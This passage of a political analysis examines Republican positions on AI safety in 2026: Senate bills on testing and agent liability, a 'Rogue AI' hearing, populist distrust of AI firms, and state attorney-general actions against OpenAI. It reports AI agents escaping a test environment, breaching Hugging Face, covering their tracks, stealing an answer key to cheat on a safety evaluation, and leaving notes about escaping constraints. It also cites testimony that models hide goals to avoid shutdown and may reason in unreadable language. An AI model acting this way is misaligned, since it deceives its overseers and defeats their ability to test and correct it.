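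Congressional leaders did not schedule a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election. In the Senate, Majority Whip John Barrasso told reporters he saw no AI proposal close to a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley avoided a direct quarrel with the administration, saying it was already doing some informal testing, which was good, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the bill at the end of the month. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

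Only two of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including Hawley, had sponsored his bill, which is a fair objection to treating it as a sign of wider change in his party. But only one of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus had sponsored it, so the list of sponsors does not support the idea that Democrats favour testing and Republicans oppose it. The list mostly shows that few senators of either party had committed themselves to this bill. Some Democrats may have wanted a stronger bill, or may not have wanted to work with Hawley.

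Republicans have been willing to work with Hawley on other AI issues. His GUARD Act, which deals with children and chatbots, had four Republican cosponsors and passed committee unanimously, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). His personal standing is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason that only Blackburn joined him on testing. Few Republican senators seem to have made loss of control a priority, which mildly supports the prediction about the average legislator. Hawley's own sponsorship is enough to refute the claim about every Republican, and the sponsor list is not evidence about voters. The lack of a vote is better evidence about party leaders than the lack of cosponsors, because leaders control the schedule.

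### The hearing on rogue agents

On 30 September 2026, Hawley held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" in the Senate subcommittee on disaster management that he chairs. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, Krishnan (2026) traces the hearing partly to a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Other accounts put the number at 1,000 or more.

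The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, adds that the agents had broken out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. This resembles the loss of control and scheming described in Hawley's testing bill. Yet the bill's ban on deployment would not have applied to the agents, because OpenAI was testing them internally and had not given outsiders access. If the models were above the bill's computing threshold, the Energy Department could have demanded information about them and tested them, but OpenAI could have kept running them in the meantime.

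Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organization Apollo Research, proposed a rule that would cover such cases. He wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers with the same access as employees test a model throughout its development. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports his argument that models increasingly recognize safety tests and may hide their goals to avoid being caught or shut down. Hobbhahn also warned that within 12 months models might develop a language that humans could not read, making their reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at 50 percent. He wanted the government to shift computing power away from that work.

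Hawley did not go as far as his witnesses. He said he was unsure that AI would drive humanity extinct, and focused on attacks that had already happened. He argued that AI agents are products, and that if a recklessly designed one shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He also rejected the AI companies' requests for an exemption from antitrust law and for a role in writing the rules. His distrust of the companies led him to conclude that Congress should write the rules without them, whereas similar distrust had led JD Vance to oppose safety rules in 2024.

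Hawley's other proposal that week, with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, was the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As Graham describes it, an operator would be liable for knowingly using an agent that would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

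The developer rule addresses a gap that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described at the hearing. Some criminal laws require prosecutors to prove intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders. If a developer's agents broke into another company's computers and no human had told them to, prosecutors might struggle to prove that anyone intended the attack. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, they could instead show that the developer should have known its agents could do this and had not taken reasonable precautions. For serious injury or death, Ohm would have gone further and imposed strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm however careful it was.

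Liability would probably make companies more careful with agents, but it would protect less against catastrophic risk than testing would. A court can act only after an attack, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. The threat of prison for executives, which Murphy raised, might deter some recklessness. But the bill is mainly about hacking, and a Republican could vote for it while agreeing with Johnson that fears of AI wiping out humanity are overstated.

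Hawley differed from many of his Republican colleagues on the subcommittee. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly raised the threat from the Chinese Communist Party and said the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged "fears" about AI but insisted that the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China. Ashley Moody of Florida was more open to new rules. She asked witnesses about transparency, information sharing and ways to make companies report incidents, although the dangers she named were fraud and harm to children. Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. The party divide at this one hearing looks much like what partisan sorting predicts, with Hawley as the exception and Moody somewhere in between.

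### Other Republicans who have acted or spoken

Several House Republicans have sponsored or cosponsored bills on the dangers of advanced AI. The table lists them and the two senators separately from Republicans who have only voiced concern.

| Republican | What they did | How it relates to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Josh Hawley, Missouri | Sponsored the testing bill and announced the liability bill | Named directly in the testing bill |
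| Sen. Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | Cosponsored the testing bill and drafted a similar program | Named directly in the testing bill |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Texas | Co-led a bill requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models | Aimed directly at systems that humans need to stop |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte, California | Co-led the Frontier Act, on large developers | Covers "catastrophic risk" through public disclosure |
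| Rep. Mike Lawler, New York | Co-led a bill on security standards for agents | Indirect, through identifying agents and who runs them |
| Sen. John Kennedy, Louisiana | Spoke at the 2023 hearing | Raised the possibility of people using AI to kill |
| Sen. Ashley Moody, Florida | Asked questions at the 2026 hearing | Indirect, through incident reporting |

Moran's bill, which he wrote with the California Democrat Ted Lieu, comes closest to Hawley's subject. It would require a human-operated shutdown mechanism in frontier models, the most capable of their time, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on the bill in July, soon after the Hugging Face breach, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. A supporter quoted in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, published by Lieu's office, argued that "Brakes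 are the reason cars go fast", meaning that people will trust AI more if they can stop it. That argument may appeal to Republicans wary of looking hostile to the industry. Unlike Hawley's testing bill, Moran's would let officials act immediately against a dangerous system, provided the shutdown mechanism still worked on a system that had learned to resist it.

Obernolte's support for safety rules is harder to interpret. His bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make large developers publish frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Some safety advocates dislike the bill for that reason, and a Republican who wanted fewer rules overall could accept the publishing requirement in exchange for the override. Lawler's bill, described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after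 Hugging Face breach* (2026), would have a federal agency write security standards that would be voluntary for most organizations.

Senate negotiators were also considering a stronger measure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft does not commit anyone to supporting the blocking power, but if Republican leaders backed such a power and brought it to a vote, that would count heavily against the prediction about leaders.

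None of these bills had reached a floor vote by the end of September 2026, so Republicans had not yet had to cast a politically risky vote on loss of control. Sponsoring a bill still commits a politician to particular rules that opponents can attack. Hawley also introduced his testing bill ten months before the Hugging Face breach, when he had less to gain from public alarm about rogue agents.

### Hawley's independence and ambitions

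Hawley often breaks with other Republicans and with President Donald Trump, as Axios noted, so his positions are a poor guide to how the average Republican legislator will behave. When a senator who rarely dissents breaks with the party, colleagues with similar views may soon follow, but Hawley could attack AI companies for years without persuading any colleagues to join him. He is still a counterexample to the claim that every Republican will oppose safety rules. His dissent doesn't affect the claim about party leaders, because he does not control the party's agenda, and his temperament is weak evidence of what Republican voters want.

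Hawley may also run for president in 2028, which is a reason to doubt that his position has hurt him much politically, even though it has put him at odds with Trump. He won a second six-year term in 2024, so Missouri's Republican primary voters cannot punish him until 2030. Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) describes his stance as one of the toughest against AI in Congress, which could help him stand out in a crowded primary. But the claim about every Republican concerns what politicians support, not why, so Hawley's mandatory testing bill contradicts it even if he wrote it to win votes.

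Hawley's ambition makes his behaviour more useful for testing the claim about Republican voters. A politician who wants the party's nomination has a strong reason to learn what its voters will reward, and Hawley has apparently concluded that many of them distrust AI. He could be wrong, or he could be thinking of the general election. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist quoted in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), thought that politicians who took up the issue would probably reach voters outside their own parties. If Hawley ran and won the nomination, the claim about party leaders could also fail quickly, because the party's most powerful cue-giver would then be someone who had written a safety bill.

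Yet Hawley has mostly told Republicans that they can win on children's safety, jobs and electricity bills. He has said much less about AI escaping human control, and at his own hearing he declined to take a position on whether AI could cause human extinction. Republican primary voters could choose him for his attacks on Big Tech without having heard of the Energy Department's testing program.

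## Distrust of Big Tech: populist media and national conservatives

Many conservatives distrusted technology companies well before ChatGPT appeared. When Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, these conservatives concluded that a few executives could silence a president. Populist broadcasters later turned the same suspicion on AI companies, as did national conservatives, who put nation, religion and family ahead of free markets. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) traces the right's resistance to AI to this older distrust. The complaints it describes range from AI defaming people to AI having a role in the end times.

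### The populist argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A few technology companies hold too much power over American life.
2. The people who run them are hostile to conservatives and have used that power against them.
3. AI will give the same people far more power.
4. The government must therefore restrain them.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast, has made the case against Big Tech's power most loudly. Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting'* quotes a New York Times interview in which he called the tech right "oligarchs" who believe in "technofeudalism", a word that likens technology billionaires to medieval lords. His criticism includes the billionaires who support Trump. "They're all lefties," he said, according to New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*.

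The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a conservative commentary from September 2026, argues that AI could multiply this power. It predicts that AI will replace search engines within a few years, so whoever runs the leading models will decide what people can find out. It warns that if left-wing companies ran all of these models, they could use AI for mass censorship.

Along with the first three steps, the call for government to restrain the companies requires some confidence that the government would use its power better than the companies use theirs. JD Vance lacked that confidence in 2024, when he suspected Big Tech of wanting regulation, and the Daily Wire commentary expresses a fear that Democrats would permit only the models they could control. Bannon's answer is to rely on a president. SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* describes him as working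 through the executive branch rather than Congress, which will appeal to populists only while they trust whoever is president.

The argument's four steps don't require AI to be dangerous in itself. Someone who accepted only this argument would have little to object to if a dozen conservative companies built the same systems, even though humans would be no less likely to lose control of them.

### What the broadcasters have said and done

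Bannon wants more than curbs on the companies' power. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter, organized by the conservative group Humans First, urging Trump to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release. Josh Hawley's testing bill requires no such approval. Bannon also helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in the Senate in 2025.

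On 15 September 2026, Bannon spoke straight after Senator Bernie Sanders at a Washington event organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that both men attacked the industry's power but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI development, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. They could support the same American testing law, but they would struggle to agree on how to stop an international AI race.

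Joe Allen works on *War Room* and wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism (the idea that people should use technology to overcome human limits). He objects to AI partly on religious grounds, and he has interviewed Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Allen wanted states to "throw sand in the gears" of AI companies, though he doubted that politics could solve the problem. He thought the outcome would depend more on what the public was willing to accept.

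Allen told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that people look to politicians for signals about what to think. This explanation of Republicans' views resembles what political scientists say about elite cues. In his view, Trump was signalling that the "tech oligarchs" would lead America to a golden age, while Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene were signalling the opposite.

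Glenn Beck, the broadcaster who founded TheBlaze, joined Bannon in signing the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. The signatures are better evidence of concern about AI risk than any speech about oligarchs, because the prohibition would apply equally to companies that conservatives liked and companies they hated. But signing did not require either broadcaster to defend a particular law.

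Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, has expressed concern both about AI's danger to humanity and about who holds power over it. On Joe Rogan's podcast in April 2024, he argued that people had a moral duty to destroy AI if it threatened humanity, and he suggested blowing up data centers. When he interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI in September 2025, he asked who had chosen the moral rules that ChatGPT follows. That question is mainly about power, and it would apply even to a perfectly controllable AI system.

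Other conservative hosts have different complaints about AI, or defend it. In Blaze Media's *Why America must PAUSE AI data centers before it's too late* (2026), Steve Deace called for a pause on building data centers, citing land seizures, the effect on local communities and the question of who benefits. A month later, according to *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026), Fox News hosts Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain were pushing back against that anger. Conservative audiences were therefore hearing conflicting cues on AI, whereas by 2010 Republican leaders were mostly giving the same cues on climate change.

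Some cues may not be sincere. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* collected posts by right-wing influencers against a bill giving Congress more say over AI chip exports. Several warned that the bill would give the Democrat Hakeem Jeffries a veto over Trump, and some used the same phrase about Democrats and their "deep state partners". The repetition suggests coordination, though it doesn't prove that anyone paid for the posts. Similar caution should apply to influencers who attack AI companies.

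### The National Conservatism Conference of September 2025

The National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, is an annual meeting of the movement's politicians and thinkers. Vance rose to prominence partly through his speeches there. About 1,200 people registered in 2025, including many administration staff. Rachel Bovard, one of the organizers, said in the opening speech that there was "no such thing as a transhuman conservatism".

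In a speech on 4 September, Senator Josh Hawley argued that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, according to his office's *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025). He said that transhumanism rejects that worth and that AI threatens that liberty by entrenching people who are already the most powerful in the world. He warned of millions of lost jobs and called for technical standards to protect children from chatbots. The passages his office published do not mention AI escaping human control, although he introduced his testing bill the same month.

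That evening, about two dozen technology leaders dined with Trump at the White House a few blocks away, with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta seated beside him. Brad Littlejohn, a conservative writer on technology, compared the two events in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. He also distinguished between the targets of the speeches. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI products for children, had denounced the AI companies' business model, and Hawley had denounced an ideology. A person can denounce either without denouncing the technology, which Littlejohn thought politics could still steer.

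Bannon came closer to denouncing the technology itself. In his closing remarks, he conceded that AI could have tremendous upsides but said nobody understood its downside. He then returned to the people in charge and questioned their loyalty to the United States.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, gave the most direct warning about catastrophic AI risk at the National Conservatism conference. In his talk, which he posted on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025), he argued that nobody understands how the best AI systems work or how to align them with human interests. He put the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at well over 50 percent and wanted every country to stop developing it immediately.

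But he spent only a few minutes on extinction, because he had found that many people were "weirdly unconcerned" about it. He spent the rest of the talk arguing that even if humanity survived, superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He appealed to his listeners' own causes, comparing superintelligent systems to immigrants who would take every job, multiply without limit and never assimilate.

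Miller also answered the objection that China would build superintelligence if America didn't. In an ordinary arms race, each country gains by arming while its rival holds back, so neither trusts a promise to stop. Miller thought superintelligence was different because the machine would defeat whichever country built it, so neither government would want to cheat on a ban once both understood this. His reasoning holds if both are nearly certain of disaster. A government that saw a 20 percent chance of disaster and an 80 percent chance of lasting dominance might still build it, and would expect its rival to do the same.

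Later at the conference, Miller confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, who had just compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller told Sankar that the AI industry shared almost no ideology with national conservatism and that its members were mostly "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who wanted mass unemployment followed by communism funded through a universal basic income. Almost all of these objections were to the kind of people who build AI. They give no reason to fear a system built by patriotic Christians, although Miller plainly would fear one.

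### Whether an alliance would make AI safety partisan

Miller told LessWrong's readers that stopping superintelligence should be "a human issue, not a partisan issue". He wrote that most people working on AI safety lean left and that they were neglecting possible allies in the party that controlled the government. News of his remarks at the conference caused an argument on the site, partly between Miller and Oliver Habryka, who runs it.

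Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, supported reaching out to conservatives but thought the talk mostly demonized people. Miller had accused "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong, among other groups, of making a god out of superintelligence. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the views of the people who had done the most work on AI safety. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that his side's main power was to stigmatize anyone building such systems. He also thought much technical safety work only helped the companies look responsible.

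Sotala's concern is serious because a listener who hears from Miller that the whole AI community is corrupt has less reason to believe its members when they warn of extinction. The Daily Wire commentary followed similar reasoning a year later, when it treated support from AI safety groups as a reason to suspect a researcher who had quit Anthropic in alarm.

Another critic on LessWrong thought the alliance would be unreliable. The critic argued that much of the right's anger was about "woke" AI, which a company could address by training a right-wing chatbot, and that Trump's followers might drop the issue if he told them AI was good. Bannon and the other signers of the Humans First letter did not drop it, even though Trump had by then promoted AI for more than a year. But they are activists with their own audiences, and ordinary Republicans may follow Trump more readily. Miller's views are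 also poor evidence of what conservatives think, because he was writing about the dangers of AI long before he spoke at NatCon.

### Distrusting the companies while doubting the danger

A person can distrust AI companies without worrying about catastrophic AI risk, and vice versa. People who distrust the companies think those in charge have too much power or bad motives, while people concerned about catastrophic risk worry about what AI systems might do, whoever builds them. Each belief makes different policies attractive.

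| Proposal | For someone who distrusts the companies | For someone who fears losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing and government approval | Attractive, unless the companies shape the rules | Attractive |
| Breaking up the largest AI companies | Attractive | Possibly harmful, since officials would have more developers to supervise |
| A ban on political bias in AI systems | Attractive | Mostly irrelevant |
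| Licences for a few trusted developers | Unattractive, since it protects those companies | Possibly attractive |
| A treaty to halt superintelligence | Depends on their view of foreign governments | Attractive |

The two beliefs clashed openly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, warned that self-improving AI could destroy humanity. After Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had hacked outside organizations, their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Altman, argued that AI development should slow down. Several Republicans took these warnings as evidence of a scheme. Ted Cruz, whose Senate committee has Hawley's testing bill, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Rick Scott recalled businesses asking him for regulation when he was governor of Florida,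 and took such requests to mean that they wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products.

House Republicans made similar arguments in interviews reported by Prior (2026) in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*. Brad Knott of North Carolina said that protecting AI for good required "more than one option". Troy Downing of Montana said that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company.

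The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small rival, and so may welcome strict rules. But a company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger, just as an established drug maker may benefit from safety trials that patients need. Downing's point is also weaker than it looks. A company that stopped alone would lose ground to its competitors, so executives who sincerely feared AI would have reason to ask for a rule that bound everyone.

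Fear of AI and skepticism about warnings of doom both cross party lines. The technology investor Roger McNamee, who blames the industry's power on decades of deference to capital, told Woolf that companies talk about doom because they need to raise trillions of dollars. He saw no way for a statistical process applied to stored data to threaten humanity's existence.

The Daily Wire commentary shows that one person can hold both beliefs despite the tension between them. It called Coxon's resignation an "op" and accused Anthropic of seeking control over its regulators. It cited as evidence his short time at the company and a donor who had invested in Anthropic and also funded groups that quickly shared his post. This evidence does not show that Anthropic planned the resignation, since people who already fear AI would naturally spread such a warning. The commentary objected to who would write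 the rules, but it still called misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with human interests, the technology's "core risk" and said trustworthy people should impose controls.

Reactions to Coxon's post followed party lines more closely than the views in the commentary would suggest. The commentary cites a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who responded by calling for AI regulation. Nineteen were Democrats, and the three Republicans were Anna Paulina Luna, Nathaniel Moran and Cruz. Cruz's remarks to Raw Story two weeks later show how little such a response can commit a politician to.

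After Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took them seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Jay Obernolte, who co-led a bill on large AI developers, feared a "Chernobyl moment" and wanted Congress to act soon. Jimmy Patronis of Florida thought AI needed a kill switch but doubted that Congress had the expertise to write good rules. Distrust of government like his hinders a safety law as much as trust in the companies would.

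### Three camps on the right

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (2026) divides conservatives into three camps. Skeptics, who include Hawley and Bannon, tend to be religious or populist and want constraints on AI. Techno-optimists, such as the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, want to develop it as fast as possible. They are the smallest camp but have money and influence in the White House. A large pro-business camp sits between the two. It dislikes regulation but is open to complaints about technology, and it includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans, most of whom know or care little about AI policy.

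The magazine lists the skeptics' worries about jobs, the power of a tiny elite, and harm to families, children and communities. It does not list losing control of AI. The skeptics also disagree about policy and, in the magazine's view, lack a clear vision of what they want instead.

Estes gave Mitchell an estimate that was much more encouraging for the skeptics. He thought populists, family advocates and people worried about national security all opposed the accelerationists and together made up at least 80 percent of Trump's base. Estes is an advocate and cited no poll for the figure. Even if the figure is right, it describes voters, so it does not contradict the magazine's account of politicians.

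The middle camp therefore matters most for the prediction about the average Republican legislator. According to The American Conservative, it usually sides with the techno-optimists but makes concessions when they require little sacrifice. On data centers, for example, many of its members want the companies to pay more for electricity but oppose stricter limits on construction. Sustained hostility from voters could push more of them toward the skeptics, according to the magazine. But angry voters could win substantial concessions from this camp on electricity bills and chatbots without persuading it to require tests of advanced models.

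## Protecting children: Republican attorneys general and state laws

Republicans have acted against AI companies more often over harm to children than over losing control of AI, and much of the action has come from state attorneys general. Each is the state's chief lawyer, and in most states voters elect them directly. They can use existing laws without waiting for a legislature or Congress to agree on AI rules.

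### How a state can pursue an AI company

An attorney general often begins with a warning letter, which cannot compel a company to do anything. The next step is a subpoena or a similar demand for documents, which a court can enforce. If the attorney general then sues and wins, a judge can fine the company, order it to compensate consumers and issue an injunction requiring it to stop or change a practice. Many companies settle first and agree to new rules.

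The main legal tool is consumer protection law. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, an article in a legal newsletter, says that in February 2025 the national association of attorneys general singled out consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection laws as among the primary ways to police AI products. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI shows how broad consumer protection law can be. In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Even without a false claim, a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

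New Mexico has already used this approach successfully against Meta, arguing that the company told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they weren't. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties and a judge later added $567 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article. Meta's settlement with other states could cost it up to $18 billion.

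### From joint letters to lawsuits

In 2025 Republican attorneys general mostly acted with Democrats. In May, Nebraska's Mike Hilgers joined a letter about Meta's chatbot exposing children to explicit content, according to his office's *AG Hilgers Joins 28 Attorneys General Expressing Concerns over Meta AI* (2025). In August, 44 attorneys general wrote to 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about chatbots having sexual conversations with children. They cited internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistants to engage in "romantic roleplay" with children as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). In December, attorneys general sent a third bipartisan letter demanding better quality control and protection for vulnerable users.

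Iowa's announcement of the August letter gives no party count, but at least 16 of the 44 signers must have been Republicans. Republicans were then attorneys general in 28 states, so the other 22 states, the District of Columbia and the five territories could have accounted for at most 28 signers.

Ken Paxton of Texas went beyond letters and, in December 2024, opened investigations into Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and 14 other companies over children's privacy and safety. In August 2025 he demanded documents from Character.AI and Meta about whether they had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health support. He had also used consumer law against an AI company in a case that did not involve children, a 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies over its claims about how rarely the AI software it sold to hospitals made mistakes. He probably risked little with voters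 by pursuing AI companies, since the Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026) names him among prominent Republican candidates who campaigned on taking on Big Tech.

Kentucky, whose attorney general is a Republican, brought the first state suit against an AI chatbot company in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the state sued the company behind Character.AI over its chatbots' human-like design. On 12 June Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect its users.

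### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Florida alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including to families, while knowing that it was dangerous. It also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters, gave false information and made minors dependent on it. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes two of the state's examples: Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the man accused of a deadly shooting at Florida State University in 2025, who had allegedly used it too.

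In its ten-count suit, Florida alleges deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, gross negligence and creating a public nuisance, and it seeks to hold OpenAI strictly liable. The federal law on children's online privacy requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, and Florida argues in one count that breaking this rule is also an unfair practice under state law. It named Altman personally because, it says, he approved the conduct and benefited from it.

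Florida wants damages and an end to the practices. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), it has asked for an order against collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. The state can also seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 10,000 children, for example, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

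OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment when Florida sued, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, still listed the case among existing suits in mid-October. Florida prosecutors had also opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the university shooting, and the Florida Attorney General said in June that the investigation was ongoing.

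### Attorneys general on escaped agents and self-improving AI

Florida's claims of deception and negligence concern ChatGPT's responses to users and OpenAI's public statements. In August 2026, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird turned to loss of control in a letter to Altman about the July breach of Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). All 15 were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. More than half of the 27 Republican attorneys general then in office signed the letter.

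According to the attorneys general, the agent carried out the intrusion to steal an answer key and cheat on its own safety evaluation. OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself about escaping the company's constraints. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers.

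Their boldest request was that OpenAI stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them in a controlled way. This would address the danger of another escape, but if OpenAI kept building stronger models in the meantime, it would know less about what they could do. The letter is good evidence that many Republican attorneys general worried publicly about control of AI, but weaker evidence that they would support a costly law, because sending a letter two weeks after a widely reported attack carries little political risk.

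On 14 October, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Seven have Republican attorneys general (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia), while Arizona's is a Democrat. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) called the effort bipartisan, whereas the Platformer article described it as having "a notable partisan cast". Platformer's description seems fairer given that split.

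The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Like New Mexico, they rely on consumer protection law and accuse the company of lying about safety. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They are also asking the courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless the company can guarantee their alignment with human values.

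Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's claim that OpenAI's recklessness had created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replied that it had strong protections for children, and said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. The cases are still early. Platformer expected OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

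Nobody knows how to guarantee that a self-improving model is aligned, so a judge who granted the states' request in full could stop OpenAI's work on such models. Hawley's testing bill would not, because it sets no standard that a model must pass. But a plaintiff can ask for far more than it expects to win, and the order would bind only one company. The request shows that these Republicans are willing to sign a demand about catastrophic AI risk, but it does not show how hard they would fight for it.

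Democrats have made similar claims. In November California's Democratic attorney general sued OpenAI over deceptive safety claims and models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The table shows the main actions by party. The minimum number of Republicans for the subpoena assumes that the 42 attorneys general included every non-Republican, as in the calculation for the August letter.

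| Action | Republicans | Total | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to 12 companies, August 2025 | At least 16 | 44 | Sexual conversations with children |
| Subpoena to OpenAI, June 2026 | At least 13 | 42 | Safety of ChatGPT users |
| Florida suit, June 2026 | 1 | 1 | Children, violence and deception |
| Letter to OpenAI, August 2026 | 15 | 15 | An agent that escaped testing |
| Eight state suits, October 2026 | 7 | 8 | ChatGPT users and rogue agents |
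| California suit, November 2026 | 0 | 1 | Deception and risks to the public |

Party poorly predicts whether an attorney general will confront OpenAI. Republicans dominate two of the later actions, but Democrats may have preferred to continue with the joint investigation or to sue separately, as California did.

### AI laws in Republican states

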